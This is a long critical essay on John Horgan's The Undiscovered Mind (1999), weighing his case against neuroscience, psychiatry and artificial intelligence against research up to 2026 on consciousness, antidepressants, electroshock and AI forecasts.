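# John Horgan's The Undiscovered Mind (1999): its case against neuroscience, psychiatry and artificial intelligence

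## The book's origin and its case against neuroscience

John Horgan's *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) is a critical survey of the sciences that study the mind. Horgan, an American journalist, was a staff writer at *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997. In his previous book, *The End of Science* (1996), he argued that particle physics, cosmology, evolutionary biology and other pure sciences were entering an era of diminishing returns. Researchers would go on refining and applying what they knew, but they might never again reach insights as deep as quantum mechanics or natural selection. One objection was that research on the mind had more revolutionary potential than any other science and deserved a fuller treatment. Horgan thought this reasonable, as he recalled in a 1999 article in *Psychological Science*, also titled "The Undiscovered Mind", and he wrote the new book in response. It covers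 what he calls mind-science: neuroscience, psychology, psychiatry, behavioural genetics, evolutionary psychology, artificial intelligence and the study of consciousness.

The book's subtitle, *How the Human Brain Defies Replication, Medication, and Explanation*, summarises Horgan's argument that scientists had made little progress in reproducing the mind's abilities in machines, treating its disorders, or explaining the mind itself. He judges each field partly by comparing its record with the claims its promoters had made for it. According to the psychiatrist Nathaniel Lehrman, in his *Review of John Horgan's "The Undiscovered Mind"*, Horgan finds two more blind alleys in the chapters on behavioural genetics and evolutionary psychology.

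### Levine's gap and Horgan's

Horgan begins with neuroscience because it seemed the field most likely to close what the philosopher Joseph Levine had named the explanatory gap. Levine introduced the term in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals; philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever pain turns out to be in the nervous system.) Levine takes from Saul Kripke the point that each statement, if true, is necessarily true. Yet each looks as though it might have been false. We can explain away that appearance for heat, because someone who imagines heat without moving molecules is really imagining something else that feels hot. We can't do the same for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Levine's *On Leaving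 Out What It's Like* makes the comparison again with water and H2O.

Kripke used this contrast to argue against materialism. Levine drew a more modest conclusion, about what we understand. Suppose pain is C-fibre firing. A full theory of the fibres could then explain what pain does, such as why a burnt hand jerks back and why a child avoids the stove afterwards. It would still not explain why the firing hurts rather than tickles or feels like nothing. As Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* points out, that does not by itself prove that experience is something beyond the physical, though in later work Levine is more doubtful that a physical account can explain why the firing hurts.

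Horgan stretches the term a long way. The gap, he writes, "could also refer to" perception, memory, reasoning and emotion, and to human behaviour. His oldest example is Socrates in Plato's *Phaedo*, who ridicules the idea that bones and muscles explain why he is sitting in prison. The true cause, Socrates says, is that the Athenians condemned him and he thought it right to stay. He is asking for reasons, which an account of his muscles doesn't give, and not about what anything feels like. The term therefore covers a puzzle about feeling, another about reasons, and much unfinished work on how the brain does things.

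Researchers could do the unfinished work bit by bit, because explaining a mental function means saying how something performs its job, and they can work that out in parts. Horgan's own chapter contains a good example. Eric Kandel of Columbia University studied *Aplysia*, a sea snail with unusually large nerve cells. The snail pulls back when a jet of water hits it, but stops responding after repeated touches. Kandel's group found that the neurons controlling the reflex then released less neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal to the next cell. When the researchers paired the water with electric shocks, the snail withdrew at the slightest touch and the neurons released more. These findings explain part of the mechanism for this very simple kind of learning. Kandel still told Horgan that memory in general was "far from solved", and that "we don't know a goddamn thing" about how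 the regions of the brain encode, store and recall a memory. Research can therefore close part of a gap about functions, even if most of it remains open. Levine's gap can't be narrowed this way, because more facts about C-fibres would not help answer his question.

### Taking the brain apart

Much of the chapter is about whether the instalments form a coherent whole. Horgan's model case is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1958 discovery in a basement laboratory at Johns Hopkins. They had put an electrode into a cat's visual cortex and were projecting spots of light and dark onto its retina, with poor results, when a slide jammed. As they eased the slide back into its slot, the neuron began to fire like "a machine gun". It was responding to the slide's edge moving across the cat's field of vision. In later experiments they found neurons that respond only to lines at a particular angle, and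 this angle changed steadily as the electrode moved through the cortex. They won a Nobel prize for the work in 1981.

Other researchers divided memory into separate functions. In the 1950s many scientists still thought memory was a single function spread throughout the brain, because Karl Lashley had found that rats with brain lesions could still run mazes. It turned out that the rats could fall back on smell or touch. By the 1990s researchers distinguished explicit from implicit memory, working from long-term memory, and procedural from episodic memory, and assigned each its own region or regions. They also recognized priming, in which people who had seen the word "octopus" too briefly to recall it were much better at completing "o-t-p-s". Brain scanners sped up this division, and some of the strongest criticism of them came from inside the field. Karl Friston, a scanning specialist in London,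 defended cataloguing active regions as a necessary first step but thought researchers had neglected the connections between them. Rodolfo Llinás of New York University called the psychiatric use of scans "phrenology", after the old practice of reading character from the bumps of the skull.

Hubel described the difficulty at the end of his book *Eye, Brain and Vision*. Separate structures handle form, colour and movement, so the information must come together somewhere when someone catches a bouncing red ball, but "where it's assembled, and how, we have no idea". Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Horgan renames it the Humpty Dumpty dilemma and extends it to every field that splits the mind into modules, instincts or computational devices and cannot explain how they work together.

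Horgan also argues from history that good science is reductionist, meaning that it finds a common element beneath many appearances, as with Newton's gravity, Darwin's natural selection and the DNA that all organisms share. Neuroscience, he says, had found no unifying theory and kept discovering more parts. Gerald Fischbach, head of neurobiology at Harvard, told him that researchers had once believed there was a single receptor for the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and now counted at least ten. Fischbach conceded that "we're not close to having a unified view of human mental life". Horgan calls this "anti-progress", because each new finding makes a coherent whole harder to imagine.

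Most of the evidence here is testimony. It is credible because Fischbach, Hubel and Kandel had every reason to promote their field, and it establishes that nobody in the late 1990s could say how the parts combined. By calling the situation "anti-progress", Horgan claims more than this testimony supports. Someone who discovers nine more receptors has still learned something, even if it is the unwelcome fact that the job is bigger than it looked. And what Horgan finds hard to imagine is weak evidence of what later researchers will manage.

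### What the monkey's neurons do

Horgan thought Patricia Goldman-Rakic of Yale was better placed than anyone to close the gap. She used macaque monkeys to study working memory, the capacity that holds a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it. In her experiments, a monkey sits in a steel frame facing a screen, with its head bolted in place. A sensor tracks its eyes, and electrodes in its frontal cortex pick up the firing of single neurons. The monkey fixes its gaze on the centre of the screen and keeps it there while a light shines briefly at one edge or corner. It has learned to wait a few seconds after the light goes off, then look directly at the place where the light had been.

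During the wait, nothing on the screen shows the animal where to look, so it must remember the location. Goldman-Rakic showed Horgan a graph of neurons that began firing when the light appeared and kept firing after it vanished. Unlike the cells that Hubel and Wiesel made famous, which respond to something in front of the eyes, these neurons were active without a stimulus. She took them to be holding the memory of one, and said, "So here you have the neurophysiology of cognition."

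The result is progress because it ties a mental act, keeping a place in mind, to activity in particular cells that lasts for the right length of time. The graph does not show what keeps the neurons firing once the light is off, or how the rest of the brain turns their firing into an eye movement at the right moment. A recording of this kind also cannot show on its own that the firing causes the correct glance rather than merely accompanying it. The experiment was not designed to answer Levine's question of whether remembering the light feels like anything to the monkey.

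Horgan frowned at the graph and admitted that he could not get from firing rates to "big concepts like memory and cognition and free will". He said philosophers had a name for this, the explanatory gap. "I think it's in your head that there's an explanatory gap," Goldman-Rakic replied. She granted that nobody had worked out the moment-to-moment changes in the cells, and that she might never explain "what makes you you, and me me", but insisted that "we are on the road to understanding human cognition".

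She has the stronger argument about memory. Horgan expects a single experiment on a few cells to explain free will, and his failure to see the connection is not evidence that there is none. He reports that Timothy Beardsley, a colleague at *Scientific American*, also felt he was missing something when he wrote about this research, but a subject can be hard to follow even when it has been explained. A reader objected more precisely in a letter to the magazine that the research shows where something happens in the brain but not how. That criticism was fair in 1997, but more experiments could answer it.

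### Variable brains and little theories

Another reason Horgan doubts that the work will get done is that brains differ too much. He starts with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through Gage's cheek and skull. Gage stayed lucid, and for decades scholars cited his case as evidence against the idea that the brain has specialised parts. Twenty years after the accident, the physician John Harlow reported that Gage, once responsible, had become profane and impatient and was "no longer Gage". Scholars gradually came to cite the case as evidence for specialised parts. At a meeting in Vermont for the accident's 150th anniversary, researchers were still debating whether the frontal cortex works as a unit.

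Alex, a British boy, was born mute with a malformed left hemisphere, the side that normally controls speech. Surgeons removed the hemisphere when he was eight to stop his seizures, and told his parents to expect no other improvement. He began to talk ten months later and was fluent by sixteen. An American patient known as J.W. learned to speak with his right hemisphere thirteen years after an operation left him mute. If the same damage has different effects in different people, and in one person at different ages, researchers cannot count on getting the same result twice. Horgan quotes the historian Jack Pressman, who wrote of lobotomy that "each patient constitutes a unique experiment".

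This is a strong objection to theories based on a handful of injured people, and Michael Gazzaniga, a pioneer of split-brain research, had come to say much the same. It is a weaker objection to neuroscience as a whole, because investigators can study many subjects and look for what they share. Variation between people can also be informative. Alex's recovery, for example, is evidence that a child's right hemisphere can take over speech.

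Joseph LeDoux of New York University agreed that his field had no Darwin, Einstein or Newton, but suggested that it might not need one. "Maybe what we need most are lots of little theories," he wrote, such as one of anxiety and another of how we hear music, with no overall theory of mind and brain. In his own research, he had conditioned rats to expect a shock after a musical tone, so that they froze when they heard it. He had shown that damage to one small structure, the lateral nucleus of the amygdala, prevented them from learning this but left their other abilities intact.

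Horgan replies that variability may defeat even the little theories, although LeDoux's work on fear already looks like one. The two men disagree about what would count as an explanation of the mind. If it has to be a single unifying theory, neuroscience had failed in 1999 and has failed since. LeDoux accepts little theories, and by that standard neuroscience had made a start and its critics would have to assess it topic by topic. Horgan ends the chapter by citing, as indirect evidence of failure, the loyalty of eminent neuroscientists to Freud, whose theories their own science could neither confirm nor refute.

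### Consciousness since 1999

Horgan returns to consciousness, Levine's original subject, in the book's last full chapter. He dismisses arguments by analogy, such as the suggestion that quantum mechanics and consciousness must be related because both are mysterious. He is milder towards neuroscience than one might expect. According to Lehrman, he supports "the neural approach to consciousness", hopes that experiments will eventually confirm it, and wonders whether the key is something fairly simple, such as the brain's oscillations at 40 cycles a second.

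One review listed 22 brain-based theories of consciousness in 2022, and a broader count in 2024 passed 200, according to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested two of the best known against each other, after supporters of both had agreed on what would count as failure. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex in a leading role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Researchers committed to neither theory showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.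 They recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

The results contradicted some predictions of both theories. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Many prefrontal electrodes registered the first burst, but in the main analysis none of the 655 registered both. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether the image was a face or an object, but little or none about which way a face was turned, though viewers could see this. Integrated information theory did better on timing, since some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. It also predicted sustained synchrony between areas there, but the researchers found only brief synchrony, though they had just 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. Ferrante and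 colleagues declined to name a winner. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test for monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

A quarter of a century after Horgan wrote, the field still has no agreed theory, but it can now run experiments that could prove its theories wrong. No result would have answered Levine's question, because the predictions concerned where and when the brain carries information about an image. Workspace theory, as *Illuminating consciousness* notes, mainly explains how information becomes available for report, and offers less explanation of why that should feel like anything. Integrated information theory does address the question, by declaring consciousness identical with integrated information. But this claim has the same form as "pain is the firing of C-fibres",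 so Levine's question applies to it too.

### Wiring diagrams and the worm

In 1979 Francis Crick used the phrase "the impossible" for things such as knowing the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) have come close, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons. Proofreaders have so far corrected the tracings of only some of the cells.

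Researchers can now do for tens of thousands of neurons what Hubel and Wiesel did one neuron at a time, and can also map the connections between them. One early result is that, across layers and visual areas, neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect with one another. This puts a small part of Humpty Dumpty back in place because it shows something general about how separate regions join up, but it does not yet explain how the brain assembles the red ball. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial neural network, trained on the same mouse's responses to natural videos, that also links what a neuron does to its anatomy.

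A map of a nervous system's connections is not enough to explain how it works. Biologists have had such a map for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons, since 1986. In 1998 Wiesel, scoffing at the official "Decade of the Brain", told Horgan that "we still don't understand how C. elegans works" and that understanding the brain would take a century, "maybe even a millennium". His remark about the worm is still true. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* says that the relation between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour "remains unresolved". A leading simulation covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive substance, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

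Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the reasons in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Nobody has yet recorded 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once. When experimenters stimulated neurons one by one and watched the others, signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside the synapses. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can forecast neural activity for up to about 20 seconds; forecasting two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Horgan's point about variability also applies to the worm, since 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals, although the animals are alike enough for researchers to pool their data.

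Neuroscience has moved more slowly than some expected. One researcher wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). But the obstacles that specialists name are missing measurements, and The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes getting them by stimulating every neuron and recording the response of every other, then building the model from the results.

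A simulation that behaves correctly may still explain nothing. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's complete wiring to a simulated fruit fly body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into commands for the fly's six legs. The hybrid walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the exercise teaches nothing about either animal. They point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the model of the worm's wiring, because all the learning happened in the translator.

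## The case against psychiatry and psychotherapy

A treatment can work even if nobody can explain how, so Horgan's case against psychiatry doesn't depend on the explanatory gap. We can check it by asking whether patients get better. He thinks some do, but he attributes most of the improvement to the placebo effect, meaning the benefit of a patient's expectations and of being cared for rather than of the treatment's specific content. He makes this argument about both talk therapy and drugs. His complaint about electroshock is that its benefits rarely last.

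### Everybody has won

When Horgan wrote, nearly 300,000 American psychotherapists offered some 450 kinds of talk therapy, according to Lehrman. Horgan claims that these therapies all work about equally well. The psychologist Saul Rosenzweig suggested in 1936 that talk therapies were equally helpful because they shared certain features, such as a caring therapist who forms a bond with the patient. This idea is called the Dodo hypothesis, after the bird in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who declares after a race that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

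Lester Luborsky of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues reviewed studies comparing psychotherapies in 1975, and Luborsky continued for decades to test whether some therapies work better than others. He found psychoanalysis, cognitive behavioural therapy and other methods equally helpful, as Horgan recounts in *Cybertherapy, placebos and the dodo effect* in Scientific American. When a study did favour one therapy, Luborsky could usually attribute the result to the researchers' preference for that therapy, a bias psychologists call the allegiance effect.

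Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, compared three treatments for depressed patients: weekly individual therapy, weekly group therapy, and one half-hour session every two weeks. To his "astonishment and chagrin", all three brought the same average relief. Frank concluded that psychotherapy works much as a placebo does, by persuading patients that they will improve. His comparison doesn't establish this, because without an untreated group nobody can tell whether the patients would have recovered anyway, or whether half an hour every two weeks is enough therapy.

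In 1977, Mary Smith and Gene Glass compared therapy with no treatment by combining 375 studies that were supposed to have assigned people at random to therapy or a control group. According to the psychologist Robyn Dawes, quoted in *Dawes on Therapy*, a randomly chosen person who had received therapy had a two-to-one chance of being better off than a randomly chosen person in the control group. If therapy did nothing, the odds would be even. Different therapies can therefore be equally effective and still work better than no treatment.

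Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have consistently found that psychotherapy works better than no treatment and better than placebo treatments. This counts against Horgan's stronger claim that talk therapy is mostly placebo, though less decisively than it would for a drug, because a placebo is harder to design for therapy. A sham therapy has to leave out the active ingredient. If Rosenzweig was right, that ingredient is the bond with the therapist, which is hard to remove and which many therapists would regard as part of the treatment.

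The Dodo hypothesis holds up better as a statement about averages than as a rule for every patient and problem. *Scientific Freud*, a blog essay that otherwise accepts the hypothesis, makes an exception for exposure therapy, in which someone with a phobia of snakes spends time with them until the fear fades. Lehrman adds that a therapy can appear useless in a study because it helps some people and harms others. Horgan hesitantly allows that therapies focused on present problems may have some value.

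### What a placebo trial measures

In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to a drug or to an inactive pill that looks the same. If the trial is double-blind, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking the drug. Both groups then have similar expectations, receive the same attention and have the same time to recover, so a difference in their results should come from the drug.

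In *Placebo Nation*, a *New York Times* column published shortly before the book, Horgan cites a US government report which concluded that about 50 per cent of severely depressed patients improved on antidepressants, against 32 per cent on a placebo. Of 100 patients given the drug, then, about 50 would improve, but about 32 of them would presumably have improved on a placebo, so the drug itself would account for the other 18. A doctor would have to treat five or six patients for one of them to benefit from the drug itself.

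The 32 don't necessarily owe their recovery to belief. Depression often lifts by itself, and people tend to enter trials when they feel especially bad. Horgan says in the same column that as many as half of untreated patients improve. If so, time may explain much of what he attributes to "the power of human belief". To measure the effect of expectation, researchers would need a third group that took no pill. Horgan also cites a Duke University study of 87 depressed elderly people, in which religiosity predicted improvement better than treatment did. But religiosity wasn't randomly assigned, so the religious patients may have differed from the others in other ways.

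Horgan relies heavily on Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg, who proposed starting from the assumption that antidepressants have no effect of their own. Greenberg argued that the trials are not really blind, because side effects such as dry mouth, constipation or sexual problems reveal who is on the drug. Patients who know they are taking the drug expect more from it. If this extra expectation accounted for ten of the recoveries in the example, the drug's own effect would fall from 18 patients in 100 to eight.

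The psychiatrist Walter Brown suggested that people with mild or moderate depression should first take a placebo, and that their doctors should tell them it is a placebo. An article in Scientific American explains that those who had not improved after four to six weeks would switch to a real drug.

### Antidepressants and Prozac since 1999

The psychologist Irving Kirsch later obtained the 38 trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used to approve six popular antidepressants. They included unpublished trials, which matters because companies have often withheld disappointing results. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that, among the 6,944 patients, those on placebo improved 82 per cent as much as those on the drugs. The difference was less than two points on the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depressive symptoms.

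A much larger set of FDA data, from 232 trials that companies submitted between 1979 and 2016, shows almost the same result. The 73,388 participants began with an average Hamilton score of about 23. Scores improved by 9.8 points on the drugs and 8.0 on placebo, so the improvement on placebo was again about 82 per cent of that on the drugs. Horgan was right that most of the improvement people experience on antidepressants would have happened without the active ingredient.

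Whether the remaining difference is trivial depends on how it is spread across patients. In the same data, 24.5 per cent of people on a drug had a large improvement, averaging 16 points, compared with 9.6 per cent on placebo. People on a drug were also less likely to have almost no improvement. One interpretation is that about 15 patients in 100 gain a great deal from the drug and most of the others gain little or nothing beyond placebo. *Hooked on Hype*, a defence of antidepressants in Psychiatric Times, takes this view.

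Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle reached a different conclusion in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response* (2023), which analysed the 57,313 participants in these trials who had severe depression. At every level of response, from the worst to the best, the drug groups did better by 3 to 14 per cent. This suggests that the benefit is spread widely, though they warn that their result depends heavily on statistical assumptions. The trials can't settle how widely the benefit is spread, because nobody can observe how the same person would have done on the other pill.

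Greenberg's objection about blinding is also unresolved. Kirsch says the drugs' advantage vanishes when they are compared with an "active placebo", a substance such as atropine that causes dry mouth. But if side effects were fooling patients, the drugs with the most noticeable ones, such as trazodone and mirtazapine, should have done best in the FDA data, and they did not. This is good evidence against the idea that antidepressants are nothing but placebos, though the database doesn't record which treatment patients guessed they were getting. Horgan came to doubt the idea too. In Scientific American's *Are Antidepressants Just Placebos with Side Effects?*, he wonders whether caffeine or beer could do as much for depression as Prozac, and writes that "even for a skeptic like me, that seems hard to believe".

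Horgan's claim that Prozac is no more effective than older antidepressants was well supported. The government report he cited in his column found no advantage for Prozac and its relatives over the tricyclics, which date from the 1950s. In the FDA data, two tricyclics, amitriptyline and clomipramine, were among the three drugs with the largest effects, although the differences between drugs were modest. Doctors also consider side effects when choosing a drug, and Prozac's supposed mildness was one of its selling points. Horgan replies that it causes sexual dysfunction in as many as three out of four users.

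Horgan puts some of the blame for Prozac's seemingly undeserved reputation on the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. According to *The mysterious mind*, Salon's review of Horgan's book, Kramer's bestseller *Listening to Prozac* dwelt on patients whom the drug had transformed and neglected those who did less well, much as Freud had built his theory on a few brilliant case histories. The publicity may then have strengthened the placebo effect.

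### Electroshock and relapse

In electroconvulsive therapy, or electroshock, doctors pass a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure of about 30 seconds. A course is usually six to 12 sessions. Horgan visited the psychologist Harold Sackeim at the New York State Psychiatric Institute and was impressed by him and his clinic, but reports that even there, fewer than eight in 100 typical patients "became well and stayed well without further intervention".

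Later figures show how Horgan's number could be so low. *Systematic review on relapse-prevention strategies following successful electroconvulsive therapy* (Rovers, van Zeijl and colleagues, 2026) gives remission rates of 50 to 80 per cent. In three trials that put successfully treated patients on a placebo, 67 to 84 per cent relapsed within 18 to 24 weeks. At worst, then, 50 patients in 100 get well and eight stay well; at best, 80 get well and about 26 stay well. Horgan's number is believable, but at the pessimistic end.

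It also depends on the words "without further intervention". Doctors normally continue treatment, which reduces relapse. In a trial by Sackeim's group, 84 per cent of patients relapsed within 24 weeks on placebo, 60 per cent on the antidepressant nortriptyline, and 39 per cent on nortriptyline with lithium. *Continuation electroconvulsive therapy combined with pharmacotherapy for depression relapse prevention* (Jelovac, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2025) pooled four trials with 254 patients and found that adding further electroshock sessions to drugs cut relapses over six months by 43 per cent. The trials were small, and the review rated two of them as having a high risk of bias.

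Even with continued treatment, about half of patients relapse within a year of electroconvulsive therapy. Nordenskjöld, von Knorring and Engström (2011), in *Predictors of Time to Relapse/Recurrence after Electroconvulsive Therapy*, found a lower rate of 34 per cent among 486 Swedish patients, but they counted only relapses that led to hospital admission or suicide. So Horgan was right that relapse is common, but he was too harsh in counting everyone who needed more treatment as a failure, since by that standard insulin would also count as a failure. Rovers and colleagues point out that relapse rates are similar after successful drug treatment.

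In Scientific American's *Return of Electro-Cures*, Horgan quotes the psychiatrist David Healy, who thinks that a high relapse rate makes electroshock a poor treatment for ordinary depression but that rescuing someone from profound melancholia is "a different matter". Jelovac and colleagues say that electroshock works much better than a sham procedure in which patients receive only the anaesthetic. Critics object that the sham trials are old and poor, a charge that *Active Placebo, the Parachute Meta-Analysis, the Nobel Prize* (2021) tries to rebut. Lehrman asserts that electroshock damages the brain, whereas *Ketamine for depression relapse prevention following electroconvulsive therapy* describes electroshock's cognitive side effects as temporary for most people.

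### Disease or symptom?

Psychiatrists who favoured physical treatments hoped to find the physical cause of each disorder. Horgan's main example of their disappointment is a 1990 study at the National Institute of Mental Health. Researchers scanned 15 people with schizophrenia and their unaffected identical twins. In all but one pair, the twin with schizophrenia had larger ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the centre of the brain. The institute's director, Lewis Judd, called this "irrefutable evidence that schizophrenia is a brain disorder".

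Horgan rightly points out that the researchers couldn't tell whether the large ventricles were a cause of schizophrenia, an effect of it, or an effect of the drugs, because a single set of scans can't show which came first. His other point is weaker. Follow-up studies found that many healthy people have large ventricles and many people with schizophrenia do not, so doctors can't use ventricle size to diagnose schizophrenia. But this doesn't contradict a difference between twins, who share their genes and so make a much closer comparison.

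Horgan is just as sceptical of chemical explanations. Serotonin does so many things in the brain, he writes, that blaming it for depression is almost as meaningless as blaming blood. He wrongly says that antipsychotic drugs such as chlorpromazine raise dopamine levels, when chlorpromazine acts mainly by blocking dopamine receptors.

Lehrman complains that Horgan concedes too much by accepting that depression is a disorder, like diabetes, when it is really a symptom, like fever. On this view, antidepressants resemble aspirin, and trials comparing them might be worthless because they ignore the real causes, such as frustration and hopelessness. That doesn't follow, because researchers can test whether aspirin lowers a fever without knowing the fever's cause. Lehrman also says that a psychiatrist who listens will always find frustrating events behind a depression, but most people who aren't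 depressed could list some too.

Horgan quotes a textbook estimate that only 20 to 30 per cent of schizophrenia patients on medication lead relatively normal lives. Lehrman responds with a report that 30 per cent recovered fully without drugs and 60 to 70 per cent became self-sufficient. These numbers can't show that the drugs made people worse unless researchers had assigned similar patients to treatment with and without drugs.

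Another psychiatrist who reviewed the book had the opposite worry, that readers would be unlikely to keep taking their medicine because Horgan lists so many failures and side effects of lithium and antipsychotic drugs. The reviewer also pointed to a rebuttal of the placebo argument and an April 2000 debate about placebo trials in a leading psychiatric journal, both published too late for the book.

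Horgan does not tell anyone to stop treatment. He writes that biological remedies, like talk therapy, "can benefit some of the people some of the time", even if most of the benefit is placebo. He was depressed in college, and says that if it happened again he would try psychotherapy, then antidepressants, and then perhaps call Sackeim. But the reviewer's concern was reasonable, and lithium is a good example. Rovers and colleagues found that, of the drugs studied after electroshock, lithium was the most consistently associated with fewer relapses.

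## The case against artificial intelligence

Horgan doubted that engineers would reproduce the mind's abilities, even though they might be able to do so without explaining the mind, just as doctors can treat an illness without understanding it. In the seventh chapter of his book, "Artificial Common Sense", he argues that decades of research had produced machines that could play chess but no general intelligence. According to Lehrman, the machines fell short even of animals and children, partly because researchers disdained emotion, which is "crucial to human cognition and creativity".

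Horgan's criticism combines three questions: whether machines can do what people do, whether they have minds, and whether building them has explained the human mind. In 1999 the answer to all three seemed to be no, so it hardly mattered which one a critic meant. The distinction matters now because the three questions no longer have the same answer.

### Rules and common sense

While researching the book in 1998, Horgan tracked down Frederick Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist. In a 1984 article that Horgan had edited, Hayes-Roth had forecast that machines would before long take over the work of doctors, lawyers, financiers and other specialists. Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* that Hayes-Roth admitted AI had not met expectations and explained that engineers can't easily adapt a chess program to do anything else. American Scientist's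 *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in the late 1990s that the field had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Nobody knew how to combine the specialists into one mind, which is AI's version of the Humpty Dumpty dilemma.

For decades most AI researchers had used symbols to stand for things in the world and written explicit rules for manipulating those symbols. SHRDLU, a well-known early program, carried out typed commands to move blocks around in a simulated world, and it worked because that world contained little except blocks.

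Researchers first ran into the common-sense problem when they tried to write programs that could understand children's stories. Suppose a girl takes an umbrella from its hook and her mother says, "Good idea." A four-year-old knows that the girl is going out, that it may rain and that people dislike getting wet. A programmer can write down each of these facts, but the list has no obvious end, and the program also has to select the ones that matter at this point in the story. Minsky had once hoped that cataloguing ten million facts would solve the problem.

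Another reviewer reports that Horgan drew on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought a longer list of facts wouldn't help. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) argues that common sense is mostly know-how rather than facts. A beginner at chess follows rules about controlling the centre and counting pieces, but a grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. Dreyfus saw no reason to think the grandmaster is still following the beginner's rules unconsciously, any more than a cyclist is still using invisible training wheels. Our sense of what matters also depends on our feelings, motives and bodies, and Dreyfus thought it hopeless to spell all this out in symbols.

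Critics objected that he had described only how expertise feels. Newell and Simon, two founders of the rule-based approach, said that the main evidence for it was the lack of any specific rival. By the late 1980s it had a rival in the artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A designer supplies examples of inputs with the right outputs, rather than rules, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the network's outputs are close to right. The designer hopes that they will also be close to right for inputs that were not among the examples.

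Neural networks had some surprising successes, but by 1999 they had not produced common sense either, so Horgan's description of the field was accurate. His evidence counted heavily against rule-based AI but much less against networks, which researchers had only recently taken up again. Dreyfus himself cautioned that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible.

### Four forecasts for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known promises in AI. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner speech in Pittsburgh that the two had written together and later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958). They announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. One reviewer of Horgan's book mistakenly dates the predictions to 1967, the year the ten years ended.

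Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, nearly thirty years later than they had predicted. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, points out that the match was not for the official title, though most people regarded Kasparov as the best player alive. Computers are now much stronger at chess than any human, so nobody would raise that objection today.

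Simon and Newell also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The best candidate in 1999 was a 1996 proof by software at Argonne National Laboratory that a short list of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s, and some of the century's great mathematicians had tried to answer it. But the software had not discovered the theorem, as Sullivan notes, so the forecast was half fulfilled at best.

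The prediction came true in May 2026, when a model built by OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (Fortune, 2026). Erdős had posed the problem, so the word "discover" might be disputed, but the model established the opposite of what he had proposed.

The forecast about music is harder to judge. Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept a computer's compositions as having "considerable aesthetic value", but didn't say how many critics. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the results were interesting. Forty years later Sullivan could not think of a piece that fulfilled the prediction. Computers can now produce a passable song in almost any style on request, but that is less than Simon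 and Newell predicted.

Simon and Newell's last forecast was that most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like. Newell worked towards this for the rest of his life. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how he moved from programs for logic and chess to Soar, a system meant as a general theory of the mind. The psychiatrist who worried that Horgan's readers would stop taking their medicine says Horgan admits that Simon was prescient, especially in predicting that programs would play "an increasingly important role in psychology". This paraphrase is generous, because Simon and Newell had said "most theories". Much of psychology had nothing to do with programs in 1999, and still doesn't. One example is Rosenzweig's explanation of why all talk therapies work equally well.

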